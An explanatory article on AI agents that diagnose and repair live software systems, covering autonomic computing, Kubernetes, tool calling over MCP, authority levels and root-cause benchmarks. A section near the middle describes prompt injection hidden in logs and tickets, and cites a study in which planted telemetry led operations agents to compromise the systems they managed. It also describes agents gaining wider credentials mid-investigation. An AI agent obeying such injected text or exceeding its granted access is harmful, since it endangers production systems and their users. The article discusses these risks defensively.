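# Self-healing and self-maintaining software run by AI agents: current tools and their limits

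## What self-healing software is and what AI agents add

Self-healing software detects its own faults and restores acceptable service with little or no human action. The simplest examples restart a program that has crashed. The newest use an AI agent, which is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result, and continues until it stops or hands over to a person. Such an agent can search a system's logs, identify a likely cause, and change the system while customers are using it. Engineers have worked on self-maintaining software for about twenty-five years, and much of the field's vocabulary is older than AI agents.

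Where no software does this work, site reliability engineers (SREs) do it. They keep live services available and fast. They watch telemetry (the metrics, logs and request traces that a running system emits) and compare it with a service-level objective (SLO), a target such as "answer 99.9% of payment requests within one second". An incident is a period in which a service misses its objectives or is at real risk of missing them.

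### Autonomic computing

In March 2001 Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, introduced "autonomic computing" in a talk at Harvard. He named it after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious effort. In October, IBM warned in a manifesto that software was becoming too complex for people to install, tune and maintain. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, by the IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003), turned the idea into a research programme. Administrators would set goals, and the system would work out how to meet them, configuring, optimising, protecting and healing itself.

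Healing was limited to installing known software patches. A diagnosis component would read the log files, match the fault to a patch, install the patch and test again. If no patch matched, the system would alert a human programmer.

The design behind all four abilities is a loop. An "autonomic manager" controls a "managed element", such as a printer, a database or a whole service. The manager monitors the element through sensors that measure, for example, response time and memory use. It analyses the readings, plans a change, and executes it through effectors, which might add a server or alter a setting. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, often a model of how the system's parts fit together. *A survey of Autonomic Computing* (Huebscher and McCann, 2008) abbreviates the loop as MAPE-K, for monitor, analyse, plan, execute and knowledge.

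Kephart and Chess expected such a system to be introduced in stages. Automation would first collect information for administrators, then suggest courses of action, and only later, as people came to trust it, make and carry out lower-level decisions. Today's schemes for how much an agent may do follow much the same order.

### The controller loop in Kubernetes

A simple version of this loop already works without AI. Kubernetes is widely used software that runs applications in containers, which package a program with almost everything it needs. An operator declares a state, such as three running copies of the payment service. A small program called a controller repeatedly compares the declared state with the observed one and requests changes to make them match. If it finds only two copies, it requests a third. The Kubernetes documentation page *Controllers* compares this to a thermostat.

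Other components similarly restart a failed container, reattach storage on another machine, and stop sending traffic to an unhealthy copy. *Borg, Omega, and Kubernetes*, a 2016 account of Google's container systems, explains that the method is robust because a controller acts on what it currently observes rather than following a remembered sequence of steps. A controller that crashes can therefore resume its work when it restarts.

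The healing is mostly replacement. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* explains that when a pod (a group of containers that run together) fails beyond recovery, the software deletes it and relies on other components to provide the healing. This process does not find out why the pod failed. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a restart does not fix a fault in the application, which somebody must deal with separately.

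### A payment service that runs out of memory

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that releases a new version of its payment service. The new version caches objects in memory for quick reuse, but nothing limits the cache's size, so memory fills up. The program stalls more and more often to clear memory it no longer needs (garbage collection), and payment calls slow down. The checkout service gets no answer in time and sends its calls again. These retries add load to the already slow payment service, and latency (the time a request takes) climbs until the service misses its SLO.

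The fault is the condition that can produce wrong behaviour, here the cache without a limit. The latency alert is a symptom, a visible sign of the problem, and the abandoned orders are the impact. Zhao and colleagues define the root cause as the earliest condition in the investigated chain that an operator could have acted on, which here is the release. Under this practical definition, the answer depends on how far back the investigation goes. If investigators also examined the shop's testing rules, they might identify a missing memory test as the root cause instead.

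Mitigation also differs from repair, because it restores service without necessarily removing the cause. Restarting the payment program empties the cache and lowers latency, but only until the cache fills again. Rolling back to an earlier version takes the faulty release out of use, but the faulty code still exists and could go out with the next release. Only a code change that limits the cache repairs the fault. Even after a rollback, the incident continues until the queues that built up behind the payment service have drained.

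### Where fixed rules stop

A controller that counts copies does not detect this incident, because every declared copy is running. If a copy runs out of memory and crashes, Kubernetes restarts it and the cache begins to refill.

Operators can write more ambitious rules. Huebscher and McCann describe the common form, "when event occurs and condition holds, then execute action". Their example adds web servers when 95% of them take longer than two seconds to respond and spare capacity exists. In the payment incident, that rule would add servers running the same release, each with its own growing cache, which would delay the problem for a while and cost money. Rules can also conflict. If the checkout and payment services both request more machines and there are not enough for both, someone must have written another rule to set which gets priority, and the conflict may not appear until the system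 is live.

Alerts have the same weakness. *AI in SRE*, a paper on Google's operations by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, points out that teams tend to add alerting logic in reaction to past problems, so it catches the failures people already know about.

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, shows that even a carefully built automated system can reach a state its rules don't cover. AWS's database service, DynamoDB, depends on DNS, the directory that turns names into network addresses. AWS runs three independent copies of a program that keeps the DNS entries current. Late on 19 October 2025, one copy was running unusually slowly and wrote an old plan over a newer one. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer, but that check was out of date by the time it wrote the plan. Another copy then deleted the old plan as part of its cleanup, which emptied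 the region's DNS entry and left the system in a state that blocked all three copies from correcting it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, engineers traced the problem to DNS within 50 minutes but did not finish restoring the entries by hand until 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the outage began.

Restoring the database exposed a different fault. The system that manages AWS's physical servers had to reconnect to a great many of them at once, and the attempts timed out before it could finish. No recovery procedure existed for this, so engineers tried several things before limiting the incoming work and restarting selected machines. Later that morning, health checks failed on healthy load balancers, and a healing rule made things worse by taking capacity out of service. Engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m. Nobody knows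 whether an AI agent would have resolved any of this faster. But each situation required someone to work out what was happening before choosing what to do, and the rules could not do that.

### What a language model changes

Engineers tried to automate this diagnosis well before language models. Their approach, called AIOps, used statistics and machine learning to flag abnormal telemetry, and later to trace a fault through the map of which service calls which. Most of these tools are fixed pipelines that use the same inputs and steps for every incident. An agent's next step depends on the result of the last one. Given the latency alert, it might query request traces and find the delay in payment calls, then check memory, then recent releases, and find that memory began to climb when the new version went out. If memory had been flat, it could have checked the network instead.

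Zhao and colleagues write one step of such an investigation as

d<sub>t</sub> ~ π(B<sub>t</sub>, O<sub>0:t</sub>, G<sub>t</sub>, K<sub>t</sub>, T, P)

where d<sub>t</sub> is the decision at time t: a query, a test, an action, a call for help, or a stop. The agent's policy π draws that decision from its current candidate causes B<sub>t</sub>, everything observed so far O<sub>0:t</sub>, the map of dependencies G<sub>t</sub>, operational knowledge K<sub>t</sub>, the available tools T, and the permissions P. One constraint applies. If the decision is an action, it must belong to the set that the agent may take without a new human decision. More evidence can make the agent surer of the cause, but it never enlarges that set.

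Self-healing software run by AI agents descends directly from autonomic computing, and researchers have said so. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2024) takes its title from Kephart and Chess's paper and examines whether language models can make that vision a reality. It describes a hierarchy of agents built to manage Sock Shop, a demonstration web shop made of microservices (small services that teams can deploy separately). The language model can interpret material with no fixed format, such as log messages, old incident notes and code changes, and pick a suitable tool in response. The older parts are still needed, because scoring thousands of metrics every minute costs less with ordinary statistics, and a language model cannot recover a measurement that nobody took.

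*Agentic Self-Healing for Data & AI Pipelines* (Eshun, Murage and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that handles known failures with fixed rules and uses agents only for incidents whose diagnosis depends on context. This division is sensible because a fixed rule can restart a crashed container without the expense of a language model, but the paper doesn't test the design experimentally.

### The eight-stage loop

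Eshun and colleagues divide self-healing into eight stages, a finer breakdown than MAPE-K. In the payment incident, a monitor *detects* the rise in latency. The system *triages* the checkout and payment alerts by grouping them into one incident and ranking its urgency. It *diagnoses* the release as the root cause and *plans* by selecting a candidate remedy, here a rollback. At the *approve* stage, a policy gate decides whether a person must confirm the plan, which may not be necessary for a minor change. The system then *remediates* by rolling back the release and *verifies* that latency and the queues have returned to normal. Finally, it *learns* by recording the episode so that the next one like it takes less time.

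The 2003 loop has no separate steps for approval, verification or learning. These steps matter more when a language model does the planning, because its plan may be well written but wrong.

The case for automating these stages rests on time, and a standard formula expresses it:

availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

"Repair" here means restoring service, so it includes mitigation as defined above. Mean time to mitigate (MTTM) is the average time from the start of an incident to restored service. Suppose a service runs for 720 hours, or thirty days, between failures. Cutting the repair time from one hour to six minutes raises availability from 720/721, or 99.86%, to 720/720.1, or 99.986%. That reduces yearly downtime from about twelve hours to about 73 minutes. If repairs still took an hour, the team would have to make failures ten times rarer, one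 every 300 days, to get the same availability.

The formula also shows that an occasional bad repair can erase the gain. If an agent restores service in six minutes nine times out of ten, but makes the tenth outage so much worse that it lasts ten hours, its average is about 65 minutes, which is slower than the engineers it replaced.

### Four levels of authority

So operators have to decide how much of the loop an agent may run alone. The numbering of published scales is confusing, so it is safer to name the levels in words. Four levels of authority cover most cases, and the table lists them beside the L0 to L4 scale that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe for Google.

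| Authority level | What the agent may do | In the payment incident | Google's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Summarise and recommend, from evidence that a person selects | Suggests likely causes of the slow calls | L1 |
| Read-only investigation | Choose its own queries, but change nothing | Searches traces and release history, and names the release | L1 |
| Approved action | Prepare a change and carry it out once a person agrees | Prepares the rollback and waits | L2 |
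| Bounded autonomous action | Make certain changes alone, within preset limits | Rolls back and notifies the engineer on call | L3 |

Google's L0 leaves everything beyond monitoring to people, so it is not in the table. Its L4 goes beyond the table's bottom row. At that level, the system would handle incidents that no playbook covers, try another mitigation if the first fails, and manage each incident to its end. Google reports that its own agent works at L2, and at L3 for minor incidents. Zhao and colleagues also use levels L0 to L4, but their L2 agent has read-only access, whereas Google's L2 agent changes production once a person approves, so a buyer can't tell from the label "level 2" whether an agent can change production.

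A tool's permissions are separate from its ability. A tool that diagnoses faults very well may have no permission to change anything, while a crude script may be allowed to restart a server at any hour.

### Acting before explaining

Engineers have always been able to mitigate a failure before fully explaining it. An engineer who sees latency jump after a release will often roll it back immediately and look for the bug later. Her colleagues can ask why she did it and compare her answer with the data she saw. A Kubernetes controller's reason for acting exists before it acts. For example, it starts another copy of a program because three copies were declared and only two were observed.

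An agent's rollback follows from a model's output, which depends on whatever logs, notes and results the model had received up to that point. No written rule connects those inputs to the action. Kephart and Chess warned that self-managing systems would greatly magnify any mistake people made in setting the goals, and that tracing such a mistake would be very difficult. The problem they described was milder, because they had in mind explicit policies that an engineer could read. An agent with enough authority could roll back the payment release in six minutes, before anyone can say why, and how much anyone can establish afterwards is an open question.

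## How an agent calls tools and runs code on a live system

A language model only produces text. For an agent to roll back the payment release, a separate program called the harness has to turn that text into an operation on the running system. The harness supplies the model with tools, runs the tool calls the model outputs, and controls what the model receives afterwards.

### One action from start to finish

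The harness first places a description of each available function in the model's input, along with the latency alert and the agent's instructions. Each description has a name, a sentence or two of plain language, and a schema that lists the function's arguments and their types. The input doesn't normally include the function's code, so the model may treat an average memory reading as a peak if the description doesn't specify which it is.

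The model then writes a tool call, which names a function and gives its arguments. This invented call, in the common data format JSON, asks for the payment service's memory use over one hour:

```json
{
  "name": "query_memory",
  "arguments": {
    "service": "payment",
    "environment": "production",
    "start": "2026-10-07T14:00:00Z",
    "end": "2026-10-07T15:00:00Z"
  }
}
```

Nothing has happened to the system at this point. The harness checks that a function with that name exists and that the arguments fit the schema. A missing end time fails this check, and so does a misspelled service name if the schema lists the allowed names, but a valid name for the wrong service passes.

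Next, the harness sends the request to the monitoring system with a credential, such as an access token, which the model need not see. The monitoring system uses the credential to decide whether to answer. Suppose it returns text showing that memory rose from 1.1 to 3.7 gigabytes on every copy running version 2.8.0. The harness adds this text to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step. It might look up the release history, find that version 2.8.0 went out just before the rise, and ask for a rollback:

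```json
{
  "name": "rollback_release",
  "arguments": {
    "service": "payment",
    "environment": "production",
    "expected_current_version": "2.8.0",
    "target_version": "2.7.4",
    "dry_run": true
  }
}
```

This call follows the same path as the memory query, but it can change production, so its designer has added arguments that guard against particular mistakes. With `dry_run` set to true, the deployment system only previews the effect. Google requires such a mode in every interface that its agents use, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues. The expected-version argument lets the deployment system refuse the call if an engineer has already replaced 2.8.0. The system must compare versions when it makes the change, because an earlier check can go out of date, as happened in the AWS outage.

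Naming the target version makes the call safe to repeat. If the network loses the reply and the agent calls again, the service still ends up at 2.7.4, whereas a function that meant "go back one version" could go back two. If the preview looks right, and a person approves where the agent's authority level requires it, the agent sends the call again with `dry_run` set to false.

### The Model Context Protocol

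The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that saves developers most of the work of connecting each harness to each monitoring or deployment system separately. An MCP server is a program that describes a system's functions and accepts calls to them. A client inside the harness fetches these descriptions and sends the calls. Google runs an MCP server called the Production Agent, which has functions for searching logs, updating incidents, shifting traffic and inspecting jobs.

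The current version of the Model Context Protocol specification is named for its release date, 2026-07-28. In November 2026 the maintainers set 30 March 2027 as the target for the next version. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers function calls, requires servers to validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean their outputs. For clients it mostly makes recommendations, such as asking a person to confirm sensitive operations and checking results before the model reads them.

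The specification also separates two kinds of error. A protocol error means the request itself was faulty, for example because it named an unknown function. An execution error means the function ran into a problem, such as a date out of range. Clients should pass execution errors to the model, which can often correct the argument and try again.

The July release changed how servers handle long operations. Earlier versions let a server store information about a client between requests. Now each request includes everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer. If a rollback takes ten minutes, the server can return an identifier for it, which the model has to include in later calls to check progress. The maintainers prefer this because the model can see the identifier, though the model might also pass it incorrectly.

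The release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes two more changes that matter for maintenance. The web request now carries the function's name in a header, so a gateway between the agent and the server can block a call to `rollback_release` without reading the rest of the message. A server can also respond to a call with a request for more input, such as a confirmation, and the client then repeats the call with that input attached. In the announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database host, gives the example of confirming a query that would delete data.

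Agents already do a lot of routine reading this way. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, reports that agents run nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. Running a query doesn't require permission to change a service.

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) notes that most published servers do not simply start and respond. It cites MCPZoo, a project that collected 64,611 servers and used agents to repair them. After the repairs, 37,288 ran well enough for researchers to study their behaviour.

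### Permission to call, and labels for risky tools

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. A server that uses authorisation over the web should follow OAuth 2.1, a draft standard for giving a program limited access without handing over a password. An authorisation server issues a token. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the MCP server then checks that the token was meant for it, that the token's scopes (named permissions) cover the request, and that the server's own rules allow the call. A monitoring server must therefore refuse a token issued for a deployment server, and it must not pass tokens on to other systems.

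Suppose one server offers both functions from the payment example, and the agent's token allows only reading. The server can leave `rollback_release` out of the list it sends, so the model doesn't see it. If the agent calls the function anyway, the server should refuse and name the missing permission. The client may then request a wider token. Under the specification, the client should request its earlier permissions along with the new one, so that it keeps the access it still needs. An agent's permissions can therefore grow during an investigation. If the agent works unattended, the server's refusal protects production only if the authorisation server also refuses to issue the wider token.

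These rules do not apply to a server that runs on the same machine as the harness and communicates with it directly. Such a server should take its credentials from its environment. On an engineer's laptop, those credentials might be the engineer's own.

MCP also lets a server label its functions with four hints. They indicate whether a function only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether a client can safely repeat it, and whether it reaches outside systems. A developer should mark `rollback_release` as changing state and safe to repeat. If a function has no labels, the client should assume that it makes destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches outside systems.

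A harness can use the labels to run reads automatically and ask for confirmation before changes. But a function labeled read-only can still delete files, so clients must not rely on labels from untrusted servers. In a March post on these labels, Model Context Protocol (2026) reported that many servers omit them and that clients differ in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. It advised developers to rely on network controls or isolation where they need a guarantee. The credential still has to limit what the agent can do.

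### Other ways to reach a system

Fixed functions and MCP servers limit an agent to operations that someone wrote in advance. An unfamiliar incident may need an operation that nobody foresaw, but more flexible methods are harder to check.

| Route | What it makes possible | What a program can check before execution | What the record can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed functions | Operations that a developer built into the harness | Function name, argument types and allowed values | Each call, its arguments and its result |
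| MCP servers | Similar functions from many systems, without a new connector for each | The same, plus the token's permissions | The same, kept by the client, server or gateway |
| Command shell | Almost anything the account may do | The command's text, which may not reveal its effects | The command and its output, but not every change it made |
| Code in a sandbox | Calculations over large data and many steps in one run | The code, and the sandbox's limits on files, network and time | The code and its output; other systems must log the calls it makes |
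| Screen control | Use of consoles that have no programming interface | The next click or keystrokes, with little about their effect | Screenshots, clicks and keystrokes |

A command shell is a text interface for running programs on a machine. It lets an agent combine existing diagnostic programs in ways no developer planned. A filter can block certain commands, but a permitted command may start a script whose contents the filter never examined. Google doesn't let its agents run raw scripts to change production. To move traffic away from a group of machines, an agent must send a request to a control system, which first checks that the remaining machines have enough capacity.

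A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a container or virtual machine, in which the agent can write and run a program without access to the rest of the host. In the payment incident, the agent could load an hour of memory readings into a sandbox, calculate how fast each copy's memory use is growing, and print the five fastest, so the model would read five lines instead of the full data. If the program crashes or fills the disk, the damage is confined to the sandbox.

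That isolation protects the machine running the sandbox, but it doesn't protect the payment service if the program inside has a network connection and a credential that can delete the service's database. If the program only needs to analyze telemetry, a team can copy the data into the sandbox and turn off its network access. If the program must fetch its own data, a read-only credential limits what it can do.

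Screen control is the last resort for an old administration console that has only a graphical interface. The harness gives the model a screenshot, and the model answers with the position of a click or the keys to press. The check before execution is weak because the coordinates don't show whether the button restarts one server or all of them. If the page changes after the screenshot, the click may land on something else.

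### Valid calls with the wrong target or time

A call can satisfy the schema and still be wrong. Zhao and colleagues point out that an action in Kubernetes must target the right level of the system. Restarting one pod affects one copy of the payment program, while restarting a node (a machine) interrupts every program running on it. Both calls may be valid under the schema and permitted by the same credential.

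Errors in time are harder to notice because the result looks normal. Suppose the alert gives 15:00 in local time and the agent queries 15:00 in universal time, which is an hour off. Memory use may have been flat during the hour it queried, so the agent rules out memory, the correct cause, and blames the network. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording each observed fact with its source and time interval. A function that reads memory use can help by including the service, version, time zone and units in its result, so the model or a reviewer has a chance to catch the mismatch.

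### How reliably models call tools

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tests whether models call a tool when they need one and then use the result. It gave 19 models 750 questions that required a call, and each tool returned a value that contradicted the answer a model might remember. The best model, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its answer correctly 86.33% of the time. It skipped the call in 11.8% of cases and ignored the returned value in only 1.74%. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, ignored the value in 30% of cases.

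During an incident, an agent that skipped a tool call would base its diagnosis on what usually goes wrong with payment services instead of on measurements from this one. But Soni tested models on single questions with simulated tools, in fields such as finance and law, and did not include the strongest models now on sale. Current agents could therefore score above 86%, and the figure does not estimate how they would do on a live system.

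Longer tasks give an early mistake time to spread. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, tested five freely downloadable models on chains of up to eight invented functions, in which each result determined the next call. They measured accuracy p<sub>t</sub> when they supplied a correct history, and accuracy g<sub>t</sub> when the model continued from its own earlier calls. The share of accuracy lost to earlier mistakes is

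L<sub>t</sub> = 1 − g<sub>t</sub>/p<sub>t</sub>

On chains of six tool calls, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.572 when it was given a correct history of earlier calls and 0.179 when it worked from its own, a drop of about 69%. Another small model's score dropped 68%, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B's dropped 19%. Qwen3.6 27B made no errors in 298 calls.

Much of the loss in the small models comes from the scoring rule, which accepted only the values on the original correct path. A model that had left the path had no way to discover those values, and none of the 869 calls made after a mistake counted as correct. When Noorain and colleagues instead scored whether each call followed correctly from the value the model held, the drop after a mistake was 15% for one small model and 32% for the other. An agent investigating the payment service can often recover from a bad query by running it again with the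 right service name. It can't recover so easily after rolling back the wrong service, so the original, stricter score is a better guide for calls that change the system than for calls that only read from it.

Even a low error rate adds up over many tool calls. If each call had a 2% chance of error, independent of the others, about 45% of thirty-call investigations would contain at least one error.

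Agents do worse when they must work across realistic applications. In *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks using simulated email, social media and document tools, no agent exceeded 50% accuracy. Small differences between scores on such tests deserve little weight. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* cites work by Bhat and colleagues in which automatic graders disagreed with people 18.5% of the time across four families of tool-calling tests. Repeated runs of a single setup differed by as much as 18.9 points. This body of work contains no comparable measurement of error per call for agents changing real production services.

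### Too much telemetry for the model to read

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. Tool descriptions, earlier results and the model's own notes take up part of it, and telemetry can quickly fill the rest. If fifty copies of the payment program each report their memory use every ten seconds, they produce 18,000 readings an hour. At ten tokens per reading (a token is a word or a piece of one), an hour of this one metric takes up 180,000 tokens.

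When the context fills up, the harness has to shorten or discard older material, possibly including the result that first pointed to the release. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe keeping each step of Google's agent to as few tokens as possible, because the model may otherwise lose track or invent facts during a long investigation.

Returning a summary instead can hide the fault. If 49 copies use 1 gigabyte each and one uses 4, the average is 1.06 gigabytes, which looks healthy. A better function would return the highest values and the fastest increases along with the average, and let the agent ask for detail. When no suitable function exists, the agent can do the same by running code in a sandbox. MCP's maintainers are also drafting an extension that sends large files straight to their destination, so the model handles only details such as name and size.

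### A successful call and a recovered service

If `rollback_release` returns without an error, the deployment system has accepted or completed the request, but the new copies may still be starting and the queues may not have drained. An agent that treats this result as success and closes the incident could leave customers waiting.

The check must therefore use the service's own measurements. Google's agent waits for a set period after acting, then checks whether the alert has cleared and investigates again if it hasn't. But an alert can clear while the underlying fault remains. If the agent had only restarted the payment program, a check five minutes later would pass, so the agent would also need to watch memory use long enough to see whether it climbs again.

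### Credentials that allow too much

Someone may give an agent an engineer's credentials because those credentials already work everywhere. An agent sent to read memory use could then also delete the payment database with a single badly chosen call. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that, with such access, one errant prompt could bring down serving systems worldwide. Google gives its agents separate identities, with access only when they need it.

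### Instructions hidden in logs and tickets

A broad credential becomes more dangerous when outsiders can influence what the agent reads. A model receives its operator's instructions and log text through the same input, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from data that looks like instructions. An attacker who gets text into that input may therefore be able to direct the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

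Logs are exposed because they record text that outsiders choose. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) gives file names and web request fields as examples, and concludes that a log is an untrusted input whenever a language model reads it. Tickets, chat messages and written procedures carry the same risk. An agent with read-only access is safer, but it might still send private data to an attacker if it can reach the outside network. MCP's maintainers note that this kind of risk depends on the combination of tools in a session, so checking each tool separately can miss it.

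*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a study in which crafted requests planted misleading telemetry and led operations agents to compromise the systems they were managing. Filtering the telemetry by its structure blocked those attacks without harming the agents' normal work. An attacker who knows about the filter may still try something it wasn't built to catch, so the agent's actions still need limits.

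*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents for network and computer operations, recommends treating such text as a lead that the agent must confirm with independent evidence before proposing a change. If a ticket blames the payment database and asks for an immediate restart, the agent would first compare the database's response times with the payment program's memory use. This also protects against honest mistakes, such as a colleague's wrong guess in a hurried ticket.

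## Finding the cause of a fault

Before an agent rolls back the payment release, it needs good reason to think the release caused the slowdown. Finding the cause usually takes several queries, and customers wait while the agent runs them. An agent that chooses its queries badly may run out of time or settle on the wrong component.

### Diagnosis as a search

When the latency alert arrives, several hypotheses fit it. Version 2.8.0 of the payment program may have a fault, the payment database may be slow, the network may be losing packets, or a sale may have brought in more customers than the payment service can handle. A useful query would give different results depending on which hypothesis is true. Looking up checkout latency again would not help, because it would be high in all four cases.

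Information theory offers a way to compare queries. If the agent gives hypothesis i a probability p<sub>i</sub>, its uncertainty in bits is

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>

and the expected gain from a query is the amount by which H should fall, averaged over the possible results:

gain = H − Σ P(result) × H(after that result)

Four equally likely hypotheses give an uncertainty of 2 bits. The agent could check the database's response times, which would be slow only if the database were the cause. This check has a one in four chance of identifying the cause and otherwise leaves three hypotheses, so it reduces the uncertainty by 0.81 bits on average. A request trace, which records how long each part of the system worked on a request, would place the delay in the database, on the network or inside the payment program. Only the last result leaves two hypotheses (the release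 and the extra customers), so the trace reduces the uncertainty by 1.5 bits on average, and the agent should fetch it first.

Real results are rarely this clear, and a language model normally picks its next query by generating text, without calculating the expected gain. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a benchmark of recorded Kubernetes faults, lists choosing queries by expected gain as a subject for future research.

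The agent can stop investigating once the remaining hypotheses require the same action. If version 2.8.0 has either a memory leak or a badly placed lock, a rollback removes the fault either way, and only the engineer who fixes the code needs to know which it was. If the remaining hypotheses require different actions and no available query can separate them, the agent should hand its evidence to a person. Wang and colleagues found that some agents inspected one abnormal pod and stopped before checking any other explanation, while others kept querying after they had seen decisive evidence, such as a setting that specified zero copies of a service.

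### Why the loudest component is often a victim

In the payment incident, the payment program's memory use slightly more than triples. Checkout keeps waiting for payment and retrying. Suppose its typical response time rises fortyfold, from 0.2 seconds to 8, and its error rate rises from 0.1% to 20%. An agent that ranks components by how much their measurements have changed will blame checkout. Restarting checkout would interrupt orders in progress and leave the payment program as slow as before.

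The trace shows that a slow request spends 7.8 of its 8 seconds in checkout waiting for payment, and almost none of that time goes to the database or the network. The delay is therefore inside the payment program, but the agent still has to work out whether the new release or the extra traffic caused it. Rising memory use doesn't settle the question, because checkout's retries have increased the number of calls, and a program holding more unfinished calls uses more memory. Comparing versions is more useful. If a few copies still run the older version, 2.7.4, receive the same traffic and show flat memory use, traffic can't explain the rise.

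Zhao and colleagues note that a root cause need not be the component with the largest anomaly score, or even the first event in time. According to *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), a disturbance spreads from a root cause to the components that depend on it, and one of these may change more than a second, milder root cause does. In that situation, RCD, an existing statistical method for finding causes in telemetry, often ranks the affected component above the milder root cause.

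In the investigations that Wang and colleagues inspected, language-model agents made a similar mistake. They focused on errors at the website's front end, high latency or a prominent processor alert, and assumed that the component with the most noticeable symptoms was the source. In TrainTicket, a demonstration booking system with 41 microservices, they blamed application services for errors that came from a shared database. When a component had failed so completely that it wrote no logs, some agents treated the empty result as a lack of evidence rather than a strong clue that the component had failed.

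### Free search and written procedures

Operations teams often write procedures for investigating familiar kinds of fault, and an agent can follow one instead of choosing every query itself. The agent in *Flow-of-Action* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for the procedure whose name best matches the fault, or writes a new one if nothing matches. It converts the procedure into code so that all the steps run together, then compares the output with past incidents to get a more specific idea of the fault. It repeats this process to narrow the search, for example from general network trouble to a broken connection between two groups of machines. A second agent judges whether the investigation has found the cause. The main agent can still depart from the procedure when something unexpected turns up.

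The test used 90 faults of nine types, which the researchers injected into Online Boutique, a demonstration shop from Google. With the model GPT-4-Turbo, the guided agent scored 64.01%, against 35.50% for an agent that chose its own steps. Each figure is the mean of two scores, one for locating the fault and one for naming its type. Both scores use the formula

accuracy = (correct answers − 0.1 × wrong answers) / total to be found

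The guided agent scored 70.89% against 47.67% on locating the fault, and 57.12% against 23.33% on identifying its type, so the procedures helped more with type than with location. When Pei and colleagues removed the procedures from a version that used an older model, its mean score fell from 54.06% to 15.39%.

That is a large effect, but GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and nine fault types in one small shop probably favour procedures that somebody can write in advance. Later experiments found smaller or negative effects. Wang and colleagues distilled procedures from successful investigations by GPT-5 and gave them to three other models. Average accuracy rose from 0.70 to 0.71 on Online Boutique and from 0.58 to 0.60 on TrainTicket, but the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-27B, fell from 0.70 to 0.63 on Online Boutique. Showing the models three complete past investigations instead raised accuracy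 to 0.79 on Online Boutique but lowered it to 0.56 on TrainTicket. An agent has to choose a relevant past case before it knows the cause, and similar symptoms may have different causes.

Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, separated the effect of a procedure from the effect of knowledge about the system. They extracted the abnormal measurements once and gave the same set to every version of their agent. On one set of 78 cases, the agent solved 11 with a fixed five-step procedure and 22 without it. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but much of the harm seemed to come from one instruction, which told the agent to prefer the component whose trouble began first. Deleting only that instruction cut the typical error in the fault's estimated start time from 700 seconds to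 34. The researchers suspect that the recordings often began with disturbances left over from the previous fault, though they did not test this.

Knowing how particular faults look made a clearer difference. The researchers gave a model the correct answer to each incident in one deployment, then had it work backwards to the evidence and write rules for telling faults apart by their measurements. On a second deployment, these rules raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 28 of 78, and the gain remained significant after correction. The second deployment had the same layout and kinds of fault, so the rules might help much less on an unfamiliar system.

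These results suggest that a team should be careful about prescribing the order of an agent's investigation and should give it more facts about the system. For the payment service, one useful fact would be that memory normally levels off at 1.2 gigabytes, even on the busiest days. An agent can use that fact whichever query it runs first.

### How often agents find the cause

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) compares the main tests of diagnosis. The four tests in this table use recorded incidents, and the agent cannot change the system.

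| Benchmark | Recorded cases | What the agent must return |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA | 335 | The faulty component, the reason, the start time, or a combination of these |
| Cloud-OpsBench | 754 | The faulty component and the type of fault |
| ORCA-bench | 884 incidents and 195 controls with no fault | Whether there is a fault, and its cause or causes |
| ITBench-AA | 59 | The deployments, pods or other objects that contributed to the failure |

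The early baseline is OpenRCA, a benchmark of software failures. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) reports that these failures come with 68 gigabytes of telemetry and that the best model at launch solved about 11% of them. For each case, the agent receives half an hour of data, around 2 gigabytes, which is far more than a model can read at once. The agent earns a full score only if it gets every requested detail right, with the failure's start time correct to within a minute.

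Scores have since risen considerably. The strongest earlier results that Gopal and Krishnan found came from RCAFlow, an agent that turns troubleshooting documents into workflows. It solved 40.44% of cases from a bank, 34.46% from an online market and 47.06% from a telecoms system. Without its knowledge base, it solved only 12.50%, 10.14% and 15.69%, so most of its advantage over the launch result depends on written knowledge. Gopal and Krishnan's own agent, using GPT-5.2 and rules written after inspecting some of the same incidents, solved 56.86% of the telecoms cases. The improvement from those rules remained when they excluded those incidents.

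GPT-5.2 scored between 11.43% and 29.41%, depending on the system, when run in the original benchmark agent. Missing data doesn't explain most of the failures, because the faulty component had abnormal measurements in the extracted data in 69 of the 70 cases that Gopal and Krishnan audited. An abnormal reading may still be too ambiguous to identify the fault. The agents had the most trouble naming the reason for the fault.

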